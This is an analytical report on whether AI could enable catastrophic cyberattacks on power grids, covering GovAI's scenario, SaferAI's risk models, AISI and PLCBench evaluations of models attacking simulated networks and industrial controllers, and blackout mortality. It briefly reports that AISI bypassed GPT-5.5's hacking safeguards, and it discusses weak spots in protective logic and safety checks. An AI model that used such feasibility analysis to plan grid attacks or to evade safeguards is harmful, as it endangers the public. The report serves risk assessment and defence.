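GovAI considered two routes. In the first, attackers physically damage critical equipment, so the power stays off until engineers repair or replace it. There is some evidence that this is possible. In 2007, researchers at an American government laboratory wrecked a large generator by remote command. But they had turned off its protective equipment beforehand, and a real attacker would have to do that secretly at many sites. In the second route, attackers trigger a cascading blackout and then prevent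 recovery. They would not need to destroy much, but they would have to keep disrupting the grid after its operators knew about the attack. Those operators could disconnect computers, send crews to substations and switch equipment by hand.

A few well-placed faults may be enough to start a large blackout under bad conditions. Knake cites a scenario in which disrupting just nine transformers causes widespread outages, and the 2003 blackout began with a handful of failures. But power usually returns within hours or days if the equipment survives. Attackers would have to do much more to keep 100 million people without power for a week, which helps explain why GovAI's estimate is larger than these numbers.

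GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route, so no one skill would make the attack easy if an AI supplied it or impossible if defenders blocked it. The main constraint appears to be the operational capacity to coordinate many different capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why it is hard to coordinate an attack across many sites. Suppose an attack needs 50 sites to fail together and has a 90% chance of success at each, independently of the others. If the attackers prepare exactly 50 sites, they have about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at all of them. If they prepare 60, they have about a 97% chance of succeeding at 50 or more. But each extra site gives defenders another chance to discover the attack. If the chance of discovery is 2% at each site, defenders have about a 70% chance of finding at least one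 of the 60 operations. A single discovery could alert the entire industry if companies shared what they found.

These figures assume that sites fail independently. If many sites used the same vulnerable product, one method might work at all of them, as it apparently did against the refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. But discovery at one site could then expose the method everywhere. A single method is also less likely to be enough because American grid equipment is spread among some 3,300 utilities. Knake thinks the grid's size helps attackers, since they could always find some unprotected systems. That would help them get started, but to cause a catastrophe they would need enough of those systems to affect the whole grid.

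Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) argues that solar panels and batteries are making the grid more resilient because attackers would have to disrupt far more targets to black it out. The Polish attack shows a drawback of relying on small sites, which may be easier to break into. It also supports the laboratory's argument, since the attackers damaged equipment but nobody lost power.

### Which attackers could do it

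Knake and GovAI both consider capable states the main candidates for carrying out such an attack. Knake estimated that attackers would need many months or even years to research their targets, enter company networks and develop ways to disable equipment. He doubted that any terrorist organisation had both the intent and the means, though he thought criminal groups might become a real threat. In 2014 the director of the National Security Agency told Congress that China and a few other countries could probably shut down the American grid.

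Some states appear to be preparing for such an attack. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes court records of a years-long hacking campaign against targets that included power companies and the Department of Energy. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the department, told McDonnell that hackers have probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting. He is particularly worried about small utilities that serve military bases and have one IT worker. Many attacks require access to an office network, but the attackers must still reach the operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, and know how to use it to unbalance a grid.

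The factor of 12,000 measures what attackers have done, and states may have held back. A country that could black out half of the United States would have good reason not to do so in peacetime, and GovAI says that top-tier states may already have the necessary capacity. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that restraint doesn't fully explain the lack of larger attacks. Russia has capable hackers, has attacked Ukraine's grid by computer several times and has shown no reluctance to cut off civilians' electricity, yet it has caused most of the damage with missiles and drones. Ukraine has had unusual practice at defending and repairing its grid, so another country might suffer more from a similar cyberattack.

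GovAI thinks that the risk of retaliation and escalation significantly restrains states from attacking outside active conflict. Knake lists reasons why a state might attack anyway, such as punishing the United States for sanctions or distracting it during a crisis. He also warns that an attacker could misjudge both the damage and the response, which he expects to be military. The probability of a catastrophic state attack therefore depends heavily on the probability of war or serious miscalculation, as well as on the attacker's technical ability.

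Countries such as Iran are harder to judge. They may have a stronger motive than the top-tier states but less ability. If AI supplied the coordination they lack, they might gain more from it than either a major power or a lone criminal would. Knake thought Iran could acquire the capability, but the British incident, even if Iran was responsible, involved only one small plant.

### The case for a $10 billion threshold

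AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor threshold for requiring costly safeguards designed for that scenario. An AI that enabled lower-skilled people to coordinate such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains, so other thresholds should matter first. It is unclear how lowering the barriers would affect top-tier states, which may already be able to carry out such an attack and mainly lack a reason to.

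GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier and suggests that they may provide more useful thresholds. At the same cost per person, $10 billion would mean 10 million people without power for a week. That is still more than 1,200 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015, but $10 billion is also the upper estimate of the damage from the 2003 blackout, which began with trees and a software fault. An attacker might therefore cause $10 billion of damage with a cascading failure that operators repaired within days, without having to prevent repairs for a week.

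A lower threshold would give an earlier warning, but it would also make companies more likely to pay for safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary. GovAI says that studying a $100 billion attack is still useful for understanding smaller attacks on infrastructure, which share many of the same steps.

### Lloyd's and Cambridge's stress test

The best-known earlier scenario is "Business Blackout", which the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published in 2015. In the scenario, as summarised by Insurance Journal, hackers cut power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, D.C. The attack costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, and insurers pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion in claims.

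The scenario assumes that malicious software damages 50 generators in the eastern grid and that their loss brings down the rest of the region. Knake notes that only 10% of the targeted generators had to fail, which implies several hundred targets, a number similar to GovAI's. In the middle version, engineers restore half of the power within three days and 90% within three weeks. The scenario takes most of the difficult steps for granted, since it assumes that the attackers have already coordinated the attack, that the damage is lasting, and that the operators cannot contain the cascade.

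The basic version of the Lloyd's scenario costs about $2,600 per person affected, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's scenario. The figure is higher partly because some areas wait much longer for power, and partly because the Lloyd's total includes five years of knock-on losses to the economy. Whether an attack counts as a $100 billion event can depend on which losses the analyst includes. Ordinary power outages already cost the American economy about $96 billion a year, according to the same study as reported by 24/7 Wall St. (2015), and commercial and industrial users bear more than 95% of that.

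Lloyd's was testing whether insurers could survive such a loss, so its scenario had to be severe and coherent but did not have to be likely. Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's considered the attack technologically possible but not necessarily likely. The test's benchmark of 1 in 200 is better understood as a standard for insurers, who must hold enough money to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, although Fortune describes it as an estimate of likelihood. Read as a probability, it would mean a 0.5% chance each year and about 5% over a decade, but there is no record of similar attacks from which anyone could have calculated that rate.

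The commentator Michael Snyder misunderstands GovAI's scenario in the same way. In *Time To Get Prepared?*, he writes that GovAI has "forecast what would happen" if AI shut down part of the grid, and he warns in his headline of an extended blackout "at any moment". GovAI chose the $100 billion first and then worked out how large a blackout would cost that much. Its figures of 100 million people and a week describe the blackout an attacker would have to cause, not the probability that anyone will cause it.

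## What AI changes for power grids

SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI, estimated how much more harm existing kinds of cyberattack would do with AI's help, rather than starting from a catastrophic blackout as GovAI did. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models for these estimates, two of them about critical infrastructure.

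### SaferAI's formula for expected harm

Each model multiplies four quantities, with harm measured in dollars:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the probability of success is itself a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(step n given step n−1)

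The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving through it.

Small improvements at each step of an attack compound. As an invented example, suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, about four times as often. If AI also doubles the number of attackers, expected harm rises about eightfold.

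When an attack needs every step to succeed, one hard step can cancel most of the benefit of making the others easier. If four steps each succeed 80% of the time and the fifth succeeds 5% of the time, the attack has about a 2% chance of success. Making the four easier steps certain raises that chance to only 5%, whereas raising the hard step's success rate to 50% raises it to about 20%. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it helps with the steps where attackers usually fail.

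### The two infrastructure models

Both infrastructure models assume that the attacker is a leading hacking organisation, at the fourth of five levels on a scale developed at RAND. In the smaller scenario, the attackers enter the office network of a regional American electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers, cross into its operational technology and open circuit breakers. Tens of thousands of customers lose power for several hours to several days. GovAI's scenario involves at least a thousand times as many people. The other infrastructure model applies the same kind of attack to a larger facility.

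Murray and colleagues estimated the harm at two levels of AI ability, defined by performance on two sets of 40 hacking tasks called Cybench and BountyBench. The lower level matches the best results they had in late 2025, about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At the higher level, AI can do every task in both sets.

In both infrastructure models, expected harm was higher with AI at the lower level than without AI, and higher still with AI at the higher level. The estimators thought that AI at the lower level could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins at large facilities, but that AI at the higher level probably could. Better AI also attracted more attackers to large facilities relative to small ones, but successful attacks increased less at the large ones, which would make sense if large facilities were better defended.

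These results are weakly supported because no panel of human experts produced them. The study's nine cybersecurity experts assessed only a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight models, SaferAI used copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both the simulated and the human experts assessed the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. If the same bias affected the infrastructure models, their results are too low, though nobody knows whether the human experts were right. The simulated experts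 also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could.

The models also leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers can use AI without its safeguards, both of which raise the estimates. They do not model rare, extremely costly attacks separately, which probably lowers the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

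The formula is least useful for attacks that nobody has made, because the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of AI assistance still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and GovAI's week-long blackout is an example of it. The formula also treats each attack as a separate event, so it leaves out the coordination of many attacks, which GovAI considers the main constraint.

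### Hacking skill in 2026

SaferAI's lower level of ability is already out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which set the Cybench score for that level, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Those tasks take experts between 8 and 12 hours. It is less clear whether any model has reached SaferAI's higher level, because AISI used different tasks.

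In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. AISI warns that the recent figures are uncertain because its tests include few long tasks.

AISI also builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, since separate tasks do not show this. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

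AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model was the first to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. In "Cooling Tower", it got stuck on ordinary computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure provided little evidence about its skill with that equipment. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of the network.

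In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The model can therefore finish "Cooling Tower", but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version of the framework reserved this level for AI that could, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. That is much harder than taking over AISI's small, undefended networks. However, OpenAI was classifying its own product, and the level concerns hacking in general, so an AI could reach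 it without knowing how to unbalance a power grid.

### From a controller to a physical effect

Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as pumps, valves and heaters. Breaking into one does not guarantee any physical effect, because the controller may overwrite the attacker's changes or a protective function may counteract them.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could get past these obstacles. The researchers connected four commercial controllers to simulated tanks and heating systems, and told agents running on five AI models to push the process into a hazardous state and hold it there for 30 seconds. In the simplest case, an agent had to keep a tank more than 85% full. The agents already had network access to the controller, but had to work out how to communicate with it and which of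 its stored values mattered.

Of 240 attempts, 75 succeeded. The record of where the others stopped has the same form as SaferAI's chain of conditional steps:

| Step | Attempts that completed it | Share of those that completed the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Find the controller's service | 191 | 80% |
| Read its data | 142 | 74% |
| Change a stored value | 141 | 99% |
| Change a value that affects the process | 137 | 97% |
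| Cause a short disturbance | 115 | 84% |
| Hold the hazardous state for 30 seconds | 75 | 65% |

The six shares multiply to 31%. Once an agent could read a controller's data, it could almost always change something too. The main obstacles were the unfamiliar communication methods at the start and the behaviour of the physical process at the end.

Success rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts (79%), while the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15. An attacker who could choose any model would use the best one, so the 79% is more relevant than the average. In a matched comparison of agents that had changed a relevant value, access to detailed measurements of the process raised the success rate from 44% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that plants should not automatically give everyone who can view detailed measurements permission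 to change the equipment's settings.

Some successes depended on gaps in the protective logic. In one process, temperatures became hazardous at 130°C, but emergency cooling started only at 135°C. The team had also deliberately left the controllers open to changes. It did not test damage to equipment, effects on a whole plant or how human operators would respond.

### What success in a simulation shows about a live grid

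These tests make it much harder to argue that AI lacks the necessary skills, at least when a system is poorly protected and the attacker has already got in. But AISI says that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so it cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Opening a circuit breaker on a grid takes one command, so an agent that reached the right equipment might find this easier than holding a tank's temperature steady. But one open breaker seldom has much effect on a grid, and a long regional blackout would require the agent to succeed at many sites.

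Reliability matters more in an attack on a live network than in a laboratory, because each failed attempt risks discovery. If an attack needs 50 successful break-ins and an AI succeeds 30% of the time, the attackers should expect to make about 167 attempts, of which 117 fail. At a 79% success rate, they would need about 63 attempts, with 13 failures. An AI that became more reliable could therefore make a coordinated attack much more practical, even if it learned no new techniques.

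AI might also help coordinate an attack, since many copies of a model can work at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work and shared results, though their target was one company's office-type systems. Attackers coordinating an attack on a grid would also have to deal with different equipment at each utility and time the physical effects carefully. Neither AISI's ranges nor PLCBench measures the ability to do this.

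Simulations can also understate the danger. AISI found that the models it tested were still improving when they reached its limit on computing for each attempt. A human team could take over where an AI gets stuck. Mythos Preview, for example, got stuck on the ordinary computers in "Cooling Tower". More realistic tests would include defenders and grid equipment. *CritBench* (2026) is a partial step toward such tests, with a framework for measuring language models' hacking skills in digital substations.

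### AI-written tools aimed at industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were using AI against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States. The attackers were studying the controllers and developing ways to exploit them, and they used AI-written scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The most heavily targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing. NSA (2026) specifies that energy means both generation and distribution.

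The attackers were looking for internet-connected controllers with poor protection, such as default passwords. Their tools could read and change a controller's data. The agencies judge that the attackers probably meant to learn about their targets and prepare to disrupt them later. The agencies list damaged equipment, safety incidents and interrupted services as possible consequences, not as events that had happened.

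The advisory officially confirms that attackers have used AI in an active campaign against operational technology. It describes people using AI to write software. It does not confirm that AI caused a blackout, and it does not mention an AI choosing targets or acting on its own.

The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools. This is plausible, but they don't say by how much. The tools relied on public information, known flaws and freely available software for communicating with the controllers, so a competent programmer might have written them without AI. The advisory is therefore better evidence that attackers find AI useful than of how much harm AI adds.

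PLCBench suggests that access to such a controller could have serious consequences. One of its four controllers was a Siemens S7-300, from a series on the agencies' list. All 60 attempts on that controller succeeded in reading its data, and GPT-5.5 achieved the hazardous state in all 12 of its attempts. A protected controller would be harder to attack than the laboratory one, and control of one controller in a power station is much less than control of a regional grid.

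The August campaign is easily confused with the one described in FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which was published in April and updated in July. According to Siemens, an advisory first published on the same day in April now also lists a Siemens controller as a target. But the August advisory does not attribute the AI-written scripts to Iran, so the April and August advisories together do not establish that Iranian hackers are using AI against American power companies.

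### Finding flaws and repairing them

The skills that help an attacker find a software flaw also help a defender find it first. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. The company gave early access mainly to technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software. Even power companies that never use the model benefit when those suppliers repair their products.

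OpenAI has limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A utility outside that group cannot use the strongest available tool to examine its own equipment. Even with access, a utility with a single IT worker might struggle to act on the results.

Restrictions do not necessarily stop attackers. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to find a way to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and the developer cannot recall. According to AISI, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best restricted ones at hacking in 2025. In July 2026 it reported a smaller gap, but cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the recent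 jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

If they do, defenders have less than a year after a new hacking ability first appears before it becomes generally available. Software companies can repair a flaw in days, but a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a controller. The agencies advise testing every update before installing it, which takes time and spare equipment. Some of the controllers on their list belong to product lines from the 1990s.

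A simple relation shows why faster discovery alone may not help. In a steady state,

known flaws awaiting repair = flaws found per month × average months to repair one

Suppose a utility learns of two flaws a month and takes 12 months to repair each. At any time, it has 24 known, unrepaired flaws. If AI raises discovery to 20 a month and repairs take just as long, it has 240. To get back to 24, it would have to repair each flaw in about five weeks. Discovery is still worthwhile, because the flaws existed before anyone found them and an attacker might have found them instead. But publishing flaws long before utilities can repair them gives attackers a list of flaws to exploit.

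Utilities can reduce the danger without waiting for flaws to be fixed. The agencies recommend disconnecting controllers from the internet, restricting who can change them, setting passwords and watching for unusual commands. These measures also protect against undiscovered flaws. They would probably have stopped much of what the August advisory describes, since the attackers were looking for exposed and badly configured equipment.

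AI may also help operators recognise an attack. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) cites research in which language models identified malicious commands to inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall may depend more on how quickly utilities act on what the models find than on which side has the better model. Attackers can act faster because they do not have to keep the power on while they work.

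### AI errors in grid operation

AI could also disrupt a grid without an attacker, if operators rely on it and it makes a mistake. Operators already use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. A bad forecast can leave too little generation in reserve, but operators expect forecast errors and keep a margin for them. An AI agent that could switch equipment on and off would leave people less time to notice an error.

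Such agents are still mostly experimental. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* describes systems in which a language model proposes an action and passes the numerical work to conventional power-system software, so the systems don't rely on the model's arithmetic. Some designs add a second agent that tests the action in a simulation first, and others use a separate program that blocks unsafe commands.

A check of this kind may fail if it uses the same information as the agent. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that an overloaded line is carrying a normal load. The agent proposes sending more power through the line, and the safety check approves the proposal because it relies on the same reading. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* points out that none of the earlier work it reviews tested agents and their safety checks with this type of corrupted evidence.

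Multiplying an AI agent's error rate by the error rate of the system checking it understates the risk when both rely on the same sensor. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous proposal once in 100 decisions and the check misses one dangerous proposal in 100. If their errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through once in 10,000 decisions. But if both fail whenever a shared sensor is wrong, and that happens once in 1,000 decisions, the rate is at least ten times as high. A measurement from a different source would protect the grid better than a second review of the same measurement.

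During the 2003 blackout in North America, operators whose alarm software had stopped working believed that their grid was healthy. AI could have helped by noticing that the control room's data no longer matched readings from neighbouring grids. It could also have made things worse by giving operators confident assessments based on out-of-date data. An AI's effect on safety depends on how capable it is, where its information comes from and what it can do without approval.

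Using several AI operators is not necessarily safer than using one. In the NRT-Bench experiment, cited in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, teams of language models ran a simulated nuclear control room, and testers manipulated them until they lost critical safety functions. Because the testers were trying to cause failure, the result does not show how often such teams would make errors by accident. In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several other countries advised companies to keep people responsible for decisions in operational technology and not to use language models for safety decisions. The US Department of Energy has since released a test environment for AI agents in such systems.

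### Data centres that disconnect together

The most concrete danger AI has added to power grids so far comes from the electricity used by data centres that run AI and other computing services, not from hacking or bad decisions by a model.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, then dropped off the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, published its findings on the incident in January 2025.

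The data centres had disconnected themselves, without any action by the utility. Data centres have batteries and generators to protect their computers, and many of their control systems count disturbances. After three dips within a minute, these systems switched the buildings to backup power and left them there until someone reconnected them by hand. The settings were sensible for each data centre, but because they were similar, the data centres disconnected together.

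A sudden surplus of power raises the frequency, and the formula for its rate of change shows how much depends on the size of the system. Assume that the spinning machines could supply full output for four seconds. In an eastern grid with 500,000 megawatts of generators running, the loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand makes the frequency rise by

60 × 1,500 / (2 × 4 × 500,000) ≈ 0.02 hertz a second

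In a Texas-sized grid with 70,000 megawatts running, the same loss of demand makes the frequency rise by about 0.16 hertz a second, seven times as fast as in the eastern grid. In 2024 the eastern grid's frequency peaked at a harmless 60.047 hertz.

Voltage was the greater concern. It rose when the demand disappeared, and operators had to switch off equipment that normally supports it. If voltage rises too far, relays disconnect generators, as they did in Spain and Portugal in 2025. No generators disconnected this way in Virginia, and customers elsewhere kept their power. But operators had not planned for so many customers to disconnect at once, though they had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station. A larger group of data centres could cause a larger surge.

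NERC set up a task force on large electricity users, such as data centres, in August 2024. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending that grid companies study how these users behave during faults and set clearer conditions for connecting them. Companies had to report on their response but did not have to follow the recommendations. NERC's mandatory standards apply to companies that generate and transmit electricity, so it influences data centres mostly through the conditions utilities set for them.

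Texas has gone further on some points. A 2025 state law requires new users of at least 75 megawatts to have equipment that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut them off in an emergency. That helps when there is too little power, but it does not stop data centres from disconnecting without warning. ERCOT calculated that its system could safely withstand a sudden loss of about 2,600 megawatts of demand. To limit such losses, it proposed that large computing sites stay connected through brief voltage dips.

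The technical fix is fairly simple compared with defending thousands of utilities against hackers. Data centres can use their batteries to get through short voltage dips, then return to the grid automatically, in stages, once the voltage is stable. Their owners have little reason to pay for this, because abrupt disconnections mainly harm other grid users.

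## Whether infrastructure collapse could end humanity

Blackouts kill people mostly by stopping other services they need to survive, a step that public warnings often omit. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* opens with an imagined attack in 2030 that stops phones, banks, fuel sales and flights while hospitals run down their backup power. The scenario ends at "chaos ensues" and includes no estimate of deaths.

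*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes infrastructure going offline, which it calls the "initial harm", from loss of life, which is part of the "impact". Spare capacity and rapid repair can reduce the impact even after an attack has succeeded. The number of deaths therefore depends heavily on whether repairs or relief arrive before reserves run out.

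### From electricity to food

In Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*, Alex Haddad, who manages grid security research at an American national laboratory, describes how a power failure leads to others. Water supplies, phone networks and fuel pumps need electricity. Without fuel, lorries stop delivering food, and without power, shops cannot keep it cold. Hospitals, police and fire services suffer too. Haddad's laboratory considers power essential to all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure.

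Most of these services have some reserve, though it varies widely from place to place:

| Service | Reserve | Roughly how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | Fuel in the tanks, but usually no power for the pumps | Sales stop at once |
| Home refrigeration | Cold air behind a closed door | 4 hours, or 48 in a full freezer |
| Mobile phone masts | Batteries, and generators at some sites | Hours, or days with a generator |
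| Piped water | Raised tanks, and generators at some pumping stations | Often about a day |
| Hospitals | Generators | Often a few days without new fuel |
| Food in a city | Stocks in the supply chain | About 3 days |

The refrigeration times come from US Department of Agriculture advice. The food estimate comes from the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), the record of a July 2008 hearing. The estimate assumes normal trade, and rationing would make the food last longer.

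These reserves also depend on one another. A hospital's generator needs fuel from a depot that may have no power. Emergency generators ran out of fuel after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*. Repair crews need fuel and phones as well, so a long blackout can slow repairs. But this dependence also means that emergency planners can support many services by supplying a little power to a few places, such as a fuel depot, where one generator can keep many lorries moving.

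### Deaths in real outages

The blackout of August 2003 left New York City without full power for about 29 hours. In "Lights Out" (2012), the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in the city during the blackout with the number normally expected and estimated about 90 excess deaths, most from disease rather than accidents. In a city of eight million, that is about one death for every 90,000 people.

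Puerto Rico's blackout lasted far longer. Hurricane Maria knocked out the island's entire grid on 20 September 2017. Only about half of customers had power again by the end of the year, and the last ones waited until August 2018. The government originally counted 64 deaths.

*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) compares deaths in Puerto Rico from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number predicted from the previous seven years' trends. Its preferred estimate is 2,975 excess deaths, with an uncertainty range of 2,658 to 3,290. That is 22% more deaths than expected, according to WHYY's *Hurricane Maria caused 2,975 deaths In Puerto Rico, independent study estimates*.

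The estimate of excess deaths depends on how many people were still on the island. Many had left after the storm, and fewer deaths would be expected in a smaller population, so the same number of death certificates implies more excess deaths. When Santos-Burgoa and colleagues used the census population without adjusting for the people who left, their estimate fell to 1,191, close to the 1,139 from a rival analysis cited in Maryland Today's *Tracking Maria's Toll*.

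Deaths rose most among people who were already vulnerable, to 33% above the expected number for men aged 65 or older and 43% above it in the poorest municipalities. George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018) reports that the risk was higher across the island for two months and stayed high for longer in the poorest areas. PreventionWeb's *Study estimates a prolonged increase in death rate in Puerto Rico* reports that, in a separate Harvard survey of households, about a third of the deaths followed delayed or blocked access to medical care.

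None of these findings describes mass starvation. Ships and aircraft kept bringing food to Puerto Rico, so its experience is weak evidence of what happens when a population's food runs out.

### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The most alarming figure about blackouts comes from a debate over nuclear weapons. Detonating a nuclear warhead high above a country would produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power equipment over a huge area. In 2001, Congress set up a commission to study the threat.

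One of its members, the physicist Lowell Wood, compared such an attack to a time machine that would return the country to the technology of a century earlier. Representative Roscoe Bartlett objected that this technology could not support today's population. Bartlett recalls Wood's answer in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse* (2005): "The population will shrink until it can be supported by the technology." The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes Wood telling an earlier hearing that a blackout of more than a year would kill "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". He also said in that answer that most Americans would die, which would mean about 150 million people or more.

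The 90% figure entered the record at the July 2008 hearing. Bartlett had read an unpublished novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which nine in ten Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. He asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and that probably about 30 million could survive in a basically rural economy.

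Later versions sounded more certain. Power Magazine reports that former CIA director James Woolsey gave Congress two estimates of the share of people who would die, two-thirds and 90%, and credited them to the commission's 2008 report. But the passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes from the EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) is much vaguer, saying only that "many people may ultimately die". SOFREP's *Experts Warn Congress a North Korean EMP Could Kill Millions* quotes Graham and Peter Pry, who had also served on the commission, warning of "up to 90 percent of all Americans" dead within a year. Their warning assumed that the grid would stay down indefinitely.

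Journalists at Popular Mechanics and Wired traced the figure to Forstchen's novel. Pry rejected this in Israel National News, saying that estimates of two-thirds to 90% were circulating before 2001 and that Forstchen had drawn on the commission's work. Wood's remark supports Pry on one point, since the reasoning is older than the book, but an older source would not be better evidence for the number.

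### What the number rests on

The published reasoning takes the American population of an earlier period as the number that could survive without modern infrastructure. The choice of period largely determines the answer:

| Point of comparison | Population then | Implied deaths out of 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Graham's rural economy | 30 million | 90% |
| The 1800s, before electric power | Under 60 million | More than 80% |
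| 1922 | 110 million | 63% |

The second comparison comes from the commission's 2017 report, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. The two-thirds estimate is based on the third comparison.

But a country's past population doesn't show how many people its land could feed. The United States had about 30 million people in 1860 because settlers were still arriving and much of the land was not yet farmed. China, which is about the same size, had more than 400 million people in 1850 without electricity or tractors.

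The first food problem would be moving grain from states like Iowa to cities like New York, where people could starve even if the country had enough. A person could live for a year on the calories in about 210 kilograms of maize, so 340 million people would need roughly 70 million tonnes. American farmers harvest more than 350 million tonnes in a normal year, most of it for animal feed, fuel and export. Stocks are much lower just before the harvest, and maize alone is a poor diet, but in many months the country would hold enough calories for everyone.

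The pessimists' best argument, and a serious danger, is that a modern population forced to change its way of life within weeks could fall well below the number that the land could support. The commission noted in 2017 that people in the 1800s had the skills and equipment to live without modern infrastructure, and that most Americans now lack both. China's farmers in 1850 already lived beside their fields, with animals, seed and tools. Nobody has calculated how far a modern population would fall, because that depends on rationing, migration, disease and violence as much as on agriculture.

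Critics of the commission mostly dispute whether an EMP attack would cause such a blackout. In *The World Won't End*, published in The National Interest, the physicist Yousaf Butt argues that a one-kiloton weapon would probably do lasting damage only to an area the size of a state, and that engineers could restart the power systems farther away. The security analyst Peter Singer points out that a country under EMP attack would already be in a nuclear war. Neither objection addresses how many people would die if the power did stay off for a year. Butt also accepts that a severe solar storm could cause electricity shortages lasting several years.

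The commission's figure is too pessimistic for a cyberattack in one respect. Bartlett's scenario assumed that the pulse had also disabled phones and most cars, leaving people to walk. Hackers who blacked out a grid would not destroy every lorry, radio and portable generator, the equipment a relief operation needs.

### A thousandfold gap

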